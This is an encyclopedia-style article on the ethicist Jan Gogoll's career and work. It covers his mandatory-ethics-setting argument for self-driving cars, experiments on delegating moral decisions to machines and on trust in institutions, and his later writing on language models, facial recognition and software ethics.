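# Jan Gogoll: career and work in business and technology ethics

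## Education, posts and collaborators

Jan Gogoll is a German researcher in business and technology ethics at the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) in Munich. His best-known argument, made with the political philosopher Julian Müller, is that all self-driving cars should have to follow the same policy when a crash is unavoidable, rather than one each user picks. He has run experiments with the economist Matthias Uhl on whether people will leave moral decisions to machines, and on misplaced trust in people over institutions. At bidt, he has written mainly about ethics in software development, most often with the ethicist Niina Zuber.

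### Training and doctorate

Gogoll took a first degree in philosophy and trained as an experimental economist for his doctorate. The author note to *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2022), a summary he wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes him as "an experimental economist by training (PhD) and a philosopher at heart (B.A.)". Experimental economists study the choices people make under controlled conditions, usually for real money. Much of what Gogoll publishes is philosophy, some of it in journals such as *Philosophy & Technology*.

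Gogoll received a Dr. rer. pol., the usual German doctorate in economics and the social sciences, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 2019. TUM lists his dissertation among those completed under Christoph Lütge, its professor of business ethics. Another of Lütge's students, Müller, completed a Dr. phil., the doctorate in philosophy, in 2015.

Gogoll's thesis is titled *Experimental and Normative Ethics: The Case of Autonomous Cars*. No copy could be found, so it is unclear whether it was a collection of papers or which of his published papers it contains. By 2019 he had published one article with Müller on crash policies for self-driving cars and another with Uhl on automation in moral matters. Both articles cover subjects close to the title, but TUM's list does not connect either to the thesis.

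Neither TUM nor bidt names the universities where he took his earlier degrees. The only source that does is *Jan Gogoll*, a profile on the executive education website Coursalytics. It lists a B.A. (2007 to 2010) and an M.Sc. (2010 to 2012) at the University of Mannheim and a stay at Aarhus University in Denmark in 2012, all without subjects. These entries need confirmation because the origin of the degree dates is unknown and much of the profile copies bidt's, including an error that gives two articles in different journals the same volume and page numbers.

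### From TUM to bidt

bidt's *Dr. Jan Gogoll*, his staff profile, mentions two earlier affiliations, both at TUM and both without dates: the Chair of Business Ethics and a junior research group called "Ethics of Digitalisation".

Lütge studied philosophy, business administration and computer science. He has held the chair since 2010, after about a decade as an assistant professor at the University of Munich (LMU) with Karl Homann, who built much of the German approach to business ethics that Lütge calls "order ethics". Self-driving cars were a current policy issue at the chair, and in 2016 Lütge joined the German transport ministry's ethics committee on automated and connected driving.

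Gogoll and Müller's *Autonomous Cars* (2016), which argues for a mandatory crash policy, appeared online the same year. Many lists date the article to 2017, the year of the printed issue. Müller came to the subject from political philosophy, having written his thesis on "polycentric democracy" and the uses of diversity. He and Gogoll published a second article in 2020, on whether the law should one day ban manual driving.

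Uhl came from economics. According to TUM's *PD Dr. Matthias Uhl*, he took his doctorate in Jena in 2011 with four studies of conflicts within a person, joined the business ethics chair in 2012 and became head of the junior research group in 2017. In Germany, such a group lets a researcher without a full professorship lead a small team. According to bidt's *Ethics of Digitization*, the project studied how to design interactions between people and computers where decisions have moral consequences. It also studied public resistance to digitization, which it often attributed to prejudice against computers in new domains.

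Gogoll and Uhl's two joint articles are *Rage against the machine* (2018), on automation in the moral domain, and *Leviathan for sale* (2020), on trust in people and in institutions. Uhl later moved to the technical university of applied sciences in Ingolstadt and now heads the Chair of Economic and Social Ethics at the University of Hohenheim.

Gogoll cannot have joined the group before 2017, when it began. The only full set of dates for the rest of the chronology again comes from Coursalytics, which lists him at TUM from 2013 to 2019, on a research stay at Georgetown University in 2017, and at the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities from 2019. The last entry probably refers to his post at bidt, which is an institute of the academy. Firmer evidence starts in May 2022, by which time Gogoll was a postdoctoral researcher at bidt and still an affiliate researcher at TUM.

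bidt studies how digital technology changes society, the economy and public life, and it brings together people from several disciplines and universities. Gogoll's main project there was EDAP, short for "Ethical Deliberation in Agile Processes", on how software teams can handle ethical questions in the course of their ordinary work. It ended on 31 December 2025, and bidt's *ethics in agile software development* names Gogoll, Zuber and the postdoctoral researcher Severin Kacianka in the project team.

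Zuber is his closest collaborator of these years. She studied philosophy, economics and sociology in Tübingen and Oregon and wrote her doctorate at LMU on developing software ethically. According to bidt's *Dr. Niina Zuber*, she had also worked as a research consultant for a software start-up. She now coordinates bidt's research on law and ethics. Her publications with Gogoll include a 2021 book on regulating facial recognition, written with Nikolaus Bauer, and a 2024 article on language models and democracy. Their textbook *Introduction to Ethical Software Development* (2026) was paid for by bidt and is free to read.

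Alexander Pretschner and Julian Nida-Rümelin worked with Gogoll and Zuber on *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2021), the article on which the 2022 summary is based, and on a 2022 article about ethics in agile processes. Pretschner is professor of software and systems engineering at TUM and a founding director of bidt. Nida-Rümelin is a philosopher and emeritus professor at LMU who served as Germany's minister of state for culture in the early 2000s.

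Gogoll's post was last confirmed in April 2026, when bidt's English site listed him as "Researcher". The older German version of the page, also titled *Dr. Jan Gogoll*, lists him as "Wissenschaftlicher Referent Forschung", roughly a research officer.

### Experiments, games and rules

The title of Gogoll's thesis joins descriptive ethics, the study of which norms people follow, with normative ethics, the study of which norms they ought to follow. Philosophers usually keep the two apart. Hochschule Osnabrück's *Was autonomes Fahren mit Ethik zu tun hat* (2019), a German introduction to the ethics of self-driving, illustrates the difference with slavery. Slaveholding in the eighteenth-century United States conformed to the conventional morality of the ruling class, but that did not make it right.

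Experimental ethics is mostly descriptive. *A brief history of Experimental Ethics* (2014), a chapter in a volume that Lütge and Uhl edited with Hannes Rusch, defines it as the empirical study of questions that traditionally belonged to moral philosophy, and traces it back to early moral psychology. A psychologist might describe a dilemma and ask people to judge it. An economist is more likely to use real money, because a generous answer in a questionnaire costs the participant nothing.

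Such an experiment cannot by itself settle what is right. If most people refuse to let a computer make a moral decision, that does not show they are right to refuse. But a normative proposal usually also depends on factual claims, such as that people will accept a rule or respond to it in a certain way, and an experiment can show such a claim to be false.

The other tool Gogoll's work borrows from economics is game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result also depends on what others choose. A "game" needs only players, the options open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two competing factories on the same river must each decide whether to filter their waste. The numbers are yearly profits in millions of euros, with factory A's profit first.

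| | B filters | B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not filter** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B filters, A earns 3 million by filtering and 4 million by not filtering. If B does not filter, A earns nothing by filtering and 1 million by not filtering. Whatever B does, A earns a million more by leaving its filter off, and the same holds for B. So both leave their filters off and earn 1 million each, although both would have earned 3 million if both had filtered. Any game has this structure if its payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: exploiting a cooperative partner (here 4 million), joint cooperation (3 million), joint selfishness (1 million) and cooperating alone (0).

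If the owner of factory A has a conscience and filters anyway, the river is somewhat cleaner, but A earns nothing, while B earns 4 and can use the money to undercut A. Appealing to the owner's virtue has therefore weakened the decent firm. If the state instead fines factories 2 million for unfiltered waste, a factory that leaves its filter off earns 2 instead of 4 when the other filters, and loses 1 instead of earning 1 when the other does not. Filtering is now the better choice in both cases, so both factories filter, both earn 3, and neither pays the fine. In this example, any fine above 1 million is enough if it is certain to be imposed.

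Order ethics takes its name from the German *Ordnung*, here the framework of rules within which people and firms compete. Homann and Lütge separate the rules of a game from the moves within it. They argue that players under competition cannot be expected to keep making moves that lose them their position. The main place for morality is therefore in the rules, which bind all competitors alike and can make decent conduct advantageous. The prisoner's dilemma was a recurring subject among their students. Lütge's list of dissertations includes one on the structure of the dilemma in ethics and another on franchising as a way out of such situations.

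Critics of this view point out that somebody has to want the rules, write them and enforce them. In the factory example, if inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 million before a factory that cares only about its expected profit installs a filter. Some honesty among owners would be much cheaper than relying on enforcement alone. Lütge took up the dispute in his 2015 book *Order Ethics or Moral Surplus*, whose title contrasts a society held together by rules with one that also needs moral motives beyond self-interest. Part of the question can be tested by experiment, and Rusch and Uhl wrote a chapter on order ethics from an experimental perspective for a 2016 volume that Lütge co-edited.

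Judging by his own texts, Gogoll shares only part of his supervisor's position, order ethics. In the 2022 summary he argues that many problems people blame on software really come from business models and the political, legal and cultural conditions behind them, which an order ethicist could accept. But he gives companies two reasons to care about ethical software: the legal and reputational consequences of getting it wrong, and the desire of firms and their employees to do the right thing for its own sake. Order ethics tries not to rely on that second motive.

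Gogoll argues most clearly in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) that ethical software development should be a question of "institutional design" rather than "individual virtue". Homann and Lütge make the same shift, but Gogoll cites neither of them. He builds instead on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could ever gather the knowledge scattered across a society.

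Gogoll also denies that bad incentives are the main obstacle. He argues that even when a developer is willing to raise a concern and a manager is willing to listen, the fact relevant to a decision can still fail to inform it, because the fact is local, partial or hard to put into words. The fine in the river example works because each factory knows that it is polluting. A fine does little for a developer who knows every technical detail of a program but doesn't see that one of them is an ethical matter.

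## Rules for self-driving cars, with Julian Müller

Gogoll and Müller's two joint articles are *Autonomous Cars*, which is about crash policies, and a later one about manual driving. Both concern choices that seem private but change other people's risk of dying on the road.

### The case for a mandatory setting

Suppose a child has fallen into the road at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and a car is too close to stop. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Nobody expects a human driver to apply a moral principle in that half second. As Gogoll and Müller point out, a computer does not panic, can process far more information and needs some default behavior, so somebody has to decide in advance what the car will do.

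People disagree about what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. Some want it to save as many lives as possible, while others think it wrong to kill one person to save several. One liberal answer is a personal ethics setting (PES), which lets each user choose how their car behaves in such a crash, based on their own convictions. This respects autonomy and spares governments and carmakers a decision they arguably lack the moral authority to make. Under a mandatory ethics setting (MES), all self-driving cars follow the same policy.

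Gogoll and Müller reject PES because of what happens when many people choose at once. They imagine a road user called Johanna, who can benefit from her own car's setting but can also become a victim of someone else's. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from their article. In an unavoidable crash, either the one occupant of a self-driving car dies or five other people do. Johanna is equally likely to be any of the six people. The table gives her risk of death in such a crash.

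| | Other cars minimize deaths | Other cars protect their occupant |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimizes deaths** | 1/6 | 1 |
| **Johanna's car protects its occupant** | 0 | 5/6 |

If all cars minimize deaths, Johanna dies only when she is the occupant, one time in six. If all cars protect their occupant, she dies whenever she is one of the five. If only hers protects its occupant, she survives in every position, because her car protects her and every other car sacrifices its occupant for the five. If only hers minimizes deaths, she dies in every position.

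Johanna cuts her risk by 1/6 if she sets her car to protect her, whatever the others do. The same is true for everyone else, so they all do this and end up with a risk of 5/6 when they could have had 1/6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two factories on the river.

Gogoll and Müller give a smaller example with two cars, one carrying one person and the other carrying two. If the cars are programmed to minimize deaths, one person always dies. If each car protects its own occupants, one or two people die depending on which car controls the outcome, an average of 1.5. Each person's risk of dying therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

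Gogoll and Müller argue that well-meaning drivers cannot make PES work, because they will notice that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them and will switch to selfish settings. They also do not expect carmakers to fix the problem by agreeing on a standard, because the industry is spread across the world and a standard that customers dislike is especially hard to sustain. They therefore conclude that the state should require manufacturers to follow one maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

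The argument for this utilitarian-sounding maxim is contractarian, because it justifies the rule by showing that each person has reason to agree to it. Johanna only has to prefer a risk of 1/6 to one of 5/6, without caring about the other five. The article leaves open much of what the maxim would mean in practice, including whether a life counts equally at any age and whether pedestrians are among the "people affected".

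The claim about well-meaning drivers is doubtful. A factory that filters its waste when its rival does not will lose money to that rival, but a driver who sets her car to save five strangers still saves them, however selfish everyone else is. If saving them was her reason for choosing that setting, she still has that reason. The dilemma arises only among people who put their own survival first, though there is some evidence that many do. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who found that people tend to approve of cars that minimize casualties but have a personal incentive to ride in ones that protect them above all else. Gogoll and Müller thought survey data of this kind gave their argument only weak support, since judging an act to be right is different from wanting a law that requires it.

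### Unequal risks and the right to choose

Johanna's numbers depend on her being equally likely to be in each position. Let *q* be the share of these crashes in which a given person is the occupant. That person's risk is *q* if all cars minimize deaths and 1 − *q* if all cars protect their occupant, so the common rule is in their interest only if *q* is below one half. A pedestrian who never rides in a car gains the most from the rule. Someone who goes everywhere alone by car and hardly ever walks may do better if all cars protect their occupants, in which case that person doesn't face a prisoner's dilemma.

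In a note about carpooling, Gogoll and Müller write that their rule would give people a reason to share rides, because a full car is less likely to be sacrificed. They welcome this for the sake of traffic and the environment. They also consider whether people might pay others to ride along as protection, but think this is unlikely to matter much. However, the rule also puts people who have to travel alone at greater risk, and an argument based on everyone's own interest needs to explain why these people should accept it.

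Other writers want to leave the choice to the user. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* proposes an "Ethical Knob" that lets the passenger choose among moral approaches, because manufacturers should not program cars to kill and the passenger should bear the burden of the decision. The prisoner's dilemma is a direct objection to this, because the passenger is also choosing for everyone outside the car. Gogoll and Müller were "highly skeptical" of the philosopher Jason Millar's related suggestion to carry over norms from medical ethics. A patient who refuses an operation mostly bears the consequences alone, but a car's owner does not.

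A better case for choice is that a compulsory rule could put people off buying self-driving cars. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, based on surveys in the UK and Japan, found that fewer people said they would buy a driverless car with a mandated setting, whichever it was, than one with no setting specified. If driverless cars prevent most crashes, a small loss of buyers can lead to more deaths than the best crash rule prevents.

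Suppose human driving causes 100 deaths, driverless cars with personal settings would cause 20 over the same distance, and a harm-minimizing rule would cut that to 19. If 60% of traffic is driverless with personal settings, 52 people die. With the mandatory rule and 59% driverless traffic, slightly more than 52 die, so losing one percentage point of uptake cancels the rule's benefit. Surveys about cars people can't yet buy are weak evidence of what they will do, and robotaxi passengers don't buy the car at all. Still, Gogoll and Müller's model compares settings among people who already have self-driving cars, so it cannot address the objection about uptake.

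### Whether to weigh lives at all

Bracanović rejects both settings and would give cars no rule for choosing one human life over another. He concedes that MES would save the most lives and expects his own proposal to save the second most, ahead of PES. But he thinks MES does too much moral damage, because the state takes a life-and-death decision away from individuals and uses some of them merely as means to save others. He adds that even utilitarians should worry, because people would live in fear that they might be sacrificed for being in the wrong street at the wrong time.

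His most useful comparison is with the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Everyone receives a number, and when two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill that person to save the patients. The lottery raises everyone's chance of survival, yet most people find it abhorrent. Gogoll and Müller's argument has the same form, so they need to explain why it supports the crash rule and not the lottery. One possible reason is that people in cars create the danger they are in, whereas the healthy donor threatens nobody. That would justify sacrificing an occupant to save pedestrians but not a pedestrian to save a full car, so it supports a narrower rule than "minimize the harm".

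Having no ethics setting is also a problem, because a car that only brakes and stays in its lane can still hit somebody, and engineers can often foresee who that will be. Even ordinary driving distributes risk. In an explainer on autonomous vehicles, bidt notes that a car that passes closer to a cyclist raises the chance of a collision and the harm the cyclist can expect from one.

Nida-Rümelin, who later wrote with Gogoll on software ethics, opposes weighing lives too. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), he and Hevelke examine a program that would weigh potential victims against each other to minimize injuries. They discuss the dangers of treating victims as instruments, raising the risk for certain groups and creating bad incentives. In a later chapter on self-driving cars, Nida-Rümelin states categorically that the right to life does not allow comparison with economic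 benefits or other lives, and that a constitutional state must not let software add lives up.

Two of his cases concern a harm-minimizing rule. In one, six people step into the road without looking, and the car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its occupant or a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Minimizing injuries would mean harming an innocent person because the six were careless. In the other, a car that cannot avoid a crash steers toward the best-armored vehicle nearby, since its occupants are the most likely to survive. Buyers would then have a reason to choose less safe cars.

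Nida-Rümelin also appeals to the "separateness of persons", John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism lets gains for some people cancel out losses for others. This objection is weaker against Gogoll and Müller, because they claim that each person's own risk falls and don't add up benefits across people. It still applies where people's exposure to risk is unequal and the rule makes somebody worse off. The incentive problem is a difficulty even on their own terms, because they defend the rule by how people respond to it and so have to take that response into account.

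### What Germany decided

Gogoll's supervisor Lütge was a member of the German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which heard Nida-Rümelin as an expert on dilemma situations. No available evidence shows that Gogoll and Müller's article influenced the commission. Its rules put human life above animals and property and forbid distinguishing between victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, though "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the rules, people who help create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

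These rules are in tension, and the commission's members did not fully agree on the reasons for them. One passage in their report comes very close to the contractarian argument that if programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it was also in the interest of the eventual victims before anyone knew who they would be. Yet the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, though it was more open to this when all the possible victims are already in immediate danger.

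The Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It contains neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to save the greater number. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, it is also unclear whether a car may treat people who are breaking traffic rules differently from people who are obeying them. A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants first when it cannot avoid endangering either them or other people. German law therefore excludes the selfish setting at the center of Gogoll and Müller's argument but has not adopted their maxim.

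### Should people still drive?

Philosophers usually treat driving as an obvious example of a risk that people may impose on one another. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* notes that most would reject a theory of risk simply because it prohibited driving. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020), Müller and Gogoll argue that people may impose this risk only if no much safer alternative exists.

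A common explanation for the permission is that the risk from any one driver is too small to matter. Müller and Gogoll reply with a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan's defense of compulsory vaccination. They take it to show that the risk in traffic is not negligible and that people do not accept such risks from others without some compensation. Mobility is an obvious candidate for that compensation.

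Countries balance safety and convenience differently, but they usually forbid needlessly dangerous behavior, such as drunk driving or reckless speeding. Even on German motorways without a general speed limit, drivers must go slowly enough to keep control of the car. If a self-driving car offers the same trip at a much lower risk, driving by hand also becomes needlessly dangerous, and the law should ban it.

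The conclusion applies only to regular traffic in a future where self-driving cars are significantly safer. Müller and Gogoll set aside emergencies in which a human might need to take control. They end by proposing a way to reconcile the ban with many people's fondness for driving.

A defender of manual driving can answer that people often impose unnecessary risks on each other. Someone who jogs on the sidewalk despite having a treadmill at home might knock a pedestrian over, but nobody thinks jogging there is wrong. A drive taken purely for fun adds the whole risk of driving. Choosing to drive manually instead of using a self-driving car adds only the difference in risk between the two, which is smaller. The defender can then ask why the law should forbid manual driving if it permits pleasure drives. Müller and Gogoll can reply that society tolerates pleasure drives today for some reason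 other than their risk being negligible, but they then have to explain why the pleasure of driving stops counting once safer cars exist.

Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, failed to derive a right to drive from rights such as freedom of movement, but found consequentialist grounds for one. The German commission considered a legal duty to use fully automated transport "ethically questionable" if it meant submitting people to technological imperatives. Nida-Rümelin expects human and automated traffic to mix for decades and thinks expropriating the owners of existing cars would be inadmissible.

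### Are driverless cars safer yet?

When Müller and Gogoll wrote, much safer self-driving cars were still a prediction. The best evidence now comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several US cities by June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

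The company calculated these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data for others to check. The human figure for injury crashes includes an upward adjustment for crashes not reported to the police. The advantage has also lasted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues had found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles they studied.

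The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two measures can differ because a fleet can have many minor collisions but few that hurt anyone.

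The empirical condition in Müller and Gogoll's argument seems to be met for injuries on city streets, at least for Waymo's cars. Deaths are harder to judge. About 1.1 people died per 100 million miles driven in the US in 2014. At that rate, average driving over Waymo's total distance would have led to only about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A national ban would also cover country roads, driving in snow and other manufacturers' cars.

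Comparing self-driving cars with the average driver also favors a ban on human driving, because the average includes old cars and drunk drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an insurance study that partly addresses this by including a comparison with newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the newest human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, close to its 92% advantage over human drivers in general. But the study does not separate out sober, careful drivers, who are the people a ban would newly affect, since drunk driving is already illegal.

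## Experiments on trust, and later writing on language models

A ban on manual driving would require people to let a machine make decisions that can kill others. Gogoll and Uhl ran experiments on how willing people are to delegate such decisions to machines, and on whether they recognize the value of rules that bind everyone. Gogoll's later writing is about how far software should replace human judgment.

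### Would people delegate to a machine?

In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) tested whether people would delegate a purely mathematical task to a machine when the result affected a third person's pay. Participants were reluctant to use the machine, and impartial observers who judged the decision to delegate were fairly critical of delegating to it.

Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people "may" have an aversion to using machines in moral matters as such. Distrust of the machine did not explain the results, and neither did a belief that it was less useful than doing the task by hand, or the other explanations they tested in a survey afterwards.

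This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. The machine also only did sums and made no moral judgment. The moral element was that someone else could lose money. People's reluctance to use a computer for sums is surprising, since few expect it to get them wrong, but it is weak evidence about whether they would let a car choose between two victims.

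*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) examined blame as a possible explanation. In the experiment, 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For some the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer then picked one answer at random, and a third person received extra money if it was correct.

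This time participants showed no sign of an aversion. The share who delegated was 46% for a person and 56% for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers. The task was different, so the result does not refute the earlier one, but an aversion to machines as such should have appeared here too.

The third person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. When the algorithm had failed, delegators received €0.44 more on average than people whose own answers had failed. With a human delegate, the difference was €0.10. Feier and colleagues concluded that delegating to machines can help people avoid punishment, and called for rules that hold companies and individuals liable for what their machines do.

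The evidence for this is weak. Feier and colleagues tested the two differences separately and found that only the first was statistically significant. The claim depends on whether the first is larger than the second, and a rough calculation from their published figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.2 for that comparison. This means that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the type of delegate made no difference.

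More recent studies find that people resist the use of machines in some roles but not in others. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People objected to a language model splitting money on someone's behalf, but not to one monitoring whether others had split it fairly.

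People may also welcome a machine that eases their conscience. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied people dividing $10 between themselves and a recipient, and concluded that AI offers a cheap, easy and hard-to-monitor way to offload moral responsibility. Uhl's later articles also give evidence of both resistance and trust. According to bidt's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Uhl*, he co-wrote *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (2022) and *Zombies in the loop?* (2022). Humans trust untrustworthy AI advisers on ethical decisions, according to the latter's subtitle. People therefore still resist machines in moral decisions, but "general aversion" no longer describes their attitude well.

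### Paying for a rule

In their other joint experiment, *Leviathan for Sale*, Gogoll and Uhl (2020) tested whether people rely too much on trust in each other when they could have a rule that enforces cooperation. The article appeared in the *European Journal of Political Economy* (volume 63, article 101898). bidt lists it under volume 74, pages 97 to 103, but those details belong to *Rage against the machine*, which appeared in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics*.

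The 304 participants, all students, played in anonymous groups of two or six. A counter rose from €0 to €15 over five minutes. Any player could press a button labeled "snap" to take the amount on the counter, which left the rest of the group with nothing. If nobody pressed it, each player received €15. Players learned only at the end whether anyone had pressed the button.

Cooperation is easier here than in a prisoner's dilemma. In the river example, each factory gains by polluting even if the other filters, whereas here a player who expects everyone else to wait does best by waiting too, because €15 is more than they would get by pressing earlier. The main reason to press is the fear that someone else will press first.

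Before the game, players could buy an institution that enforced cooperation by disabling the button. Each player stated the most they would pay, from €0 to €15, and the computer drew a random price of at least €1. If the lowest offer in the group was at least as high as the price, the button stopped working and everyone paid that price. Players could not gain by misstating what the institution was worth to them.

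| | Groups of two | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Players who never pressed | 61% | 59% |
| Average offer to disable the button | €4.43 | €5.66 |
| Average earnings with the button working | €7.58 | €1.46 |
| Average earnings with the button disabled, if players paid their full offer | €10.57 | €9.34 |

Players were about equally cooperative in both group sizes, but the results were very different. If 60% of people cooperate, two strangers will both cooperate 36% of the time, while six strangers will all cooperate less than 5% of the time. In groups of six, the average player earned €13.54 less than under full cooperation but had offered only €5.66 to prevent this loss. Even the players who did best with a working button, mostly those who pressed first, would have earned more with it disabled.

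Gogoll and Uhl call trusting in people instead of institutions the "atavistic fallacy". They build on David Hume, who thought that natural sentiments support cooperation within small groups but not among strangers, and on Friedrich Hayek, who warned that instincts formed in small bands are a poor guide to a large market society. They suggest that teaching children why societies need institutions may be as valuable as teaching them to be good people.

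The experiment shows that players undervalued the institution but not why, because Gogoll and Uhl did not ask them how many others they expected to press. In groups of two, players who never pressed offered €3.59 on average. If they cared only about expected earnings, this implies that they thought the other player was about 76% likely to wait. In a group of six, five other players that reliable would all wait only about a quarter of the time, so the institution should have been worth about €11 to a cooperator, but the average offer was €5.19. Players may have undervalued the institution partly because they underestimated how quickly small risks add up.

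The choices of those who pressed are harder to explain by wrong beliefs about others. A player who takes the money at €5 earns at most €5, so disabling the button is worth at least €10 to that player. By this standard, 14 of the 30 who pressed in groups of two and 60 of the 94 in groups of six had offered too little. Gogoll and Uhl attribute this to people's failure to foresee their own urge to press. Some may also have misunderstood the pricing procedure, although they had practiced it.

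Each participant played only once, so nobody could learn from a bad result. Gogoll and Uhl point to an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which people could move between a group that punished free riders and one that did not. Most people chose the group without punishment at first, but all eventually chose the group with it.

The institution for sale also always worked, and nobody could abuse it. Someone who hesitates to give a real government more power may have good reasons that the experiment leaves out. The results support the general idea behind the mandatory ethics setting, that goodwill among strangers is not enough, but the benefits of a particular rule still have to outweigh its drawbacks.

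### Language models and the practice of judgment

*Vox Populi, Vox ChatGPT* (2024), which Gogoll wrote with Zuber, considers what happens to a democracy if its citizens let language models argue for them. It starts from Kant's account of judgment, the ability to see how a rule applies to a particular case. Rules alone cannot teach judgment, because people would need judgment to apply them. They have to learn it through practice, and writing and arguing are good practice.

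Zuber and Gogoll think democracy needs this skill because democracy is an exchange of reasons between free and equal people, not just a way of adding up preferences. Their "Substitution argument" is that people who leave their reasoning to a model may lose the skill or never acquire it. Their "Authenticity argument" is that users can mistake a model's text for their own view because they wrote the prompt, and that it becomes unclear who is responsible for the text's claims. A third argument concerns the role of facts in public debate.

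The Substitution argument depends on when people delegate. Zuber and Gogoll think it can be unwise to keep doing laborious work by hand after mastering it, just as it is impractical to do complex arithmetic without a machine. The danger comes from delegating a skill before learning it. They therefore want schools to teach children to form and express their own thoughts instead of relying only on a model. They write that it is an empirical question when a skill is secure enough to delegate.

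They also argue that language models calculate likely sequences of words and lack human judgment. The Substitution argument does not depend on this claim. People are more tempted to let a model reason for them when it reasons well, so progress in AI makes the worry greater.

Zuber and Gogoll accept that models can also help citizens, for example by explaining party programs. They recall Plato's complaint that a written text cannot answer questions and note that a chatbot can. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further and argues that language models can be useful in the informal public sphere, where people seek information and hold their leaders to account, though they should be kept out of formal democratic decisions.

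Gogoll had been more optimistic about universities a year earlier, in March 2023, when he, Pretschner and the legal scholar Dirk Heckmann welcomed ChatGPT in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* as an opportunity for overdue exam reform. According to bidt's *FAZ guest article about ChatGPT in exam situations*, they argued that a ban would be hard to enforce and compared ChatGPT to the pocket calculator, which shifted mathematics exams "from arithmetic to comprehension". They also argued that some exams should assess how well students work with ChatGPT.

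This is compatible with the later article only if students have already learned the underlying skill. An exam that allows ChatGPT cannot easily show whether a student could have made the argument alone, and many students are still learning to do that. A ban is hard to enforce mainly for work done at home, since a university can supervise a written exam or hold an oral one.

Pretschner and Heckmann have since addressed part of this problem in *Tiefgreifende Umbrüche*, an article on AI in teaching and exams. They write that students must always have basic knowledge at hand, while AI can generate specialist knowledge for them to check. In *The Broader Picture*, Smuha (2025) reports that some universities allow generative AI unless a course forbids it, while others forbid it unless a course allows it.

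### Facial recognition

In *Gesichtserkennung*, a discussion paper on regulating facial recognition, Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber (2021) distinguished between uses of the technology. They saw no need for new rules on authentication, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. Classification assigns characteristics to a face, such as age or signs of an illness, and they considered it acceptable only in narrow areas such as health care, with voluntary consent.

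Identification searches a database for an unknown face. Bauer and colleagues did not object in principle to police comparing a suspect on video with their own databases. But they wanted Germany to hold off on any law allowing facial recognition in public spaces until a broad debate had established whether society accepts it. Even then, they wanted its use to require a judge's order and either a concrete danger to something like life or liberty or a particularly serious crime to solve, and to be limited to a few places, such as train stations, and to the time needed. They also wanted lawmakers to consider the total amount of state surveillance as well as the new measure.

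It is hard to say when such a debate is over, and a majority can accept surveillance that wrongs a minority. Bauer and colleagues partly avoid the second problem by requiring public acceptance in addition to the constitutional conditions.

In a 2017 trial of facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the best system had an average hit rate of 82.8% in the second test phase. Bauer and colleagues argue that even complete reliability would not make such a system lawful.

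### Who answers for code that AI writes?

In an interview with bidt about the EDAP project and the textbook with Zuber, Gogoll said that AI coding assistants make ethical responsibility "more important rather than less so". He argued that the assistants generate code quickly but do not understand the social or moral context in which it will be used, and take no responsibility for data protection, fairness, security or possible harm. He said developers will therefore write less code themselves and spend more time checking and selecting it.

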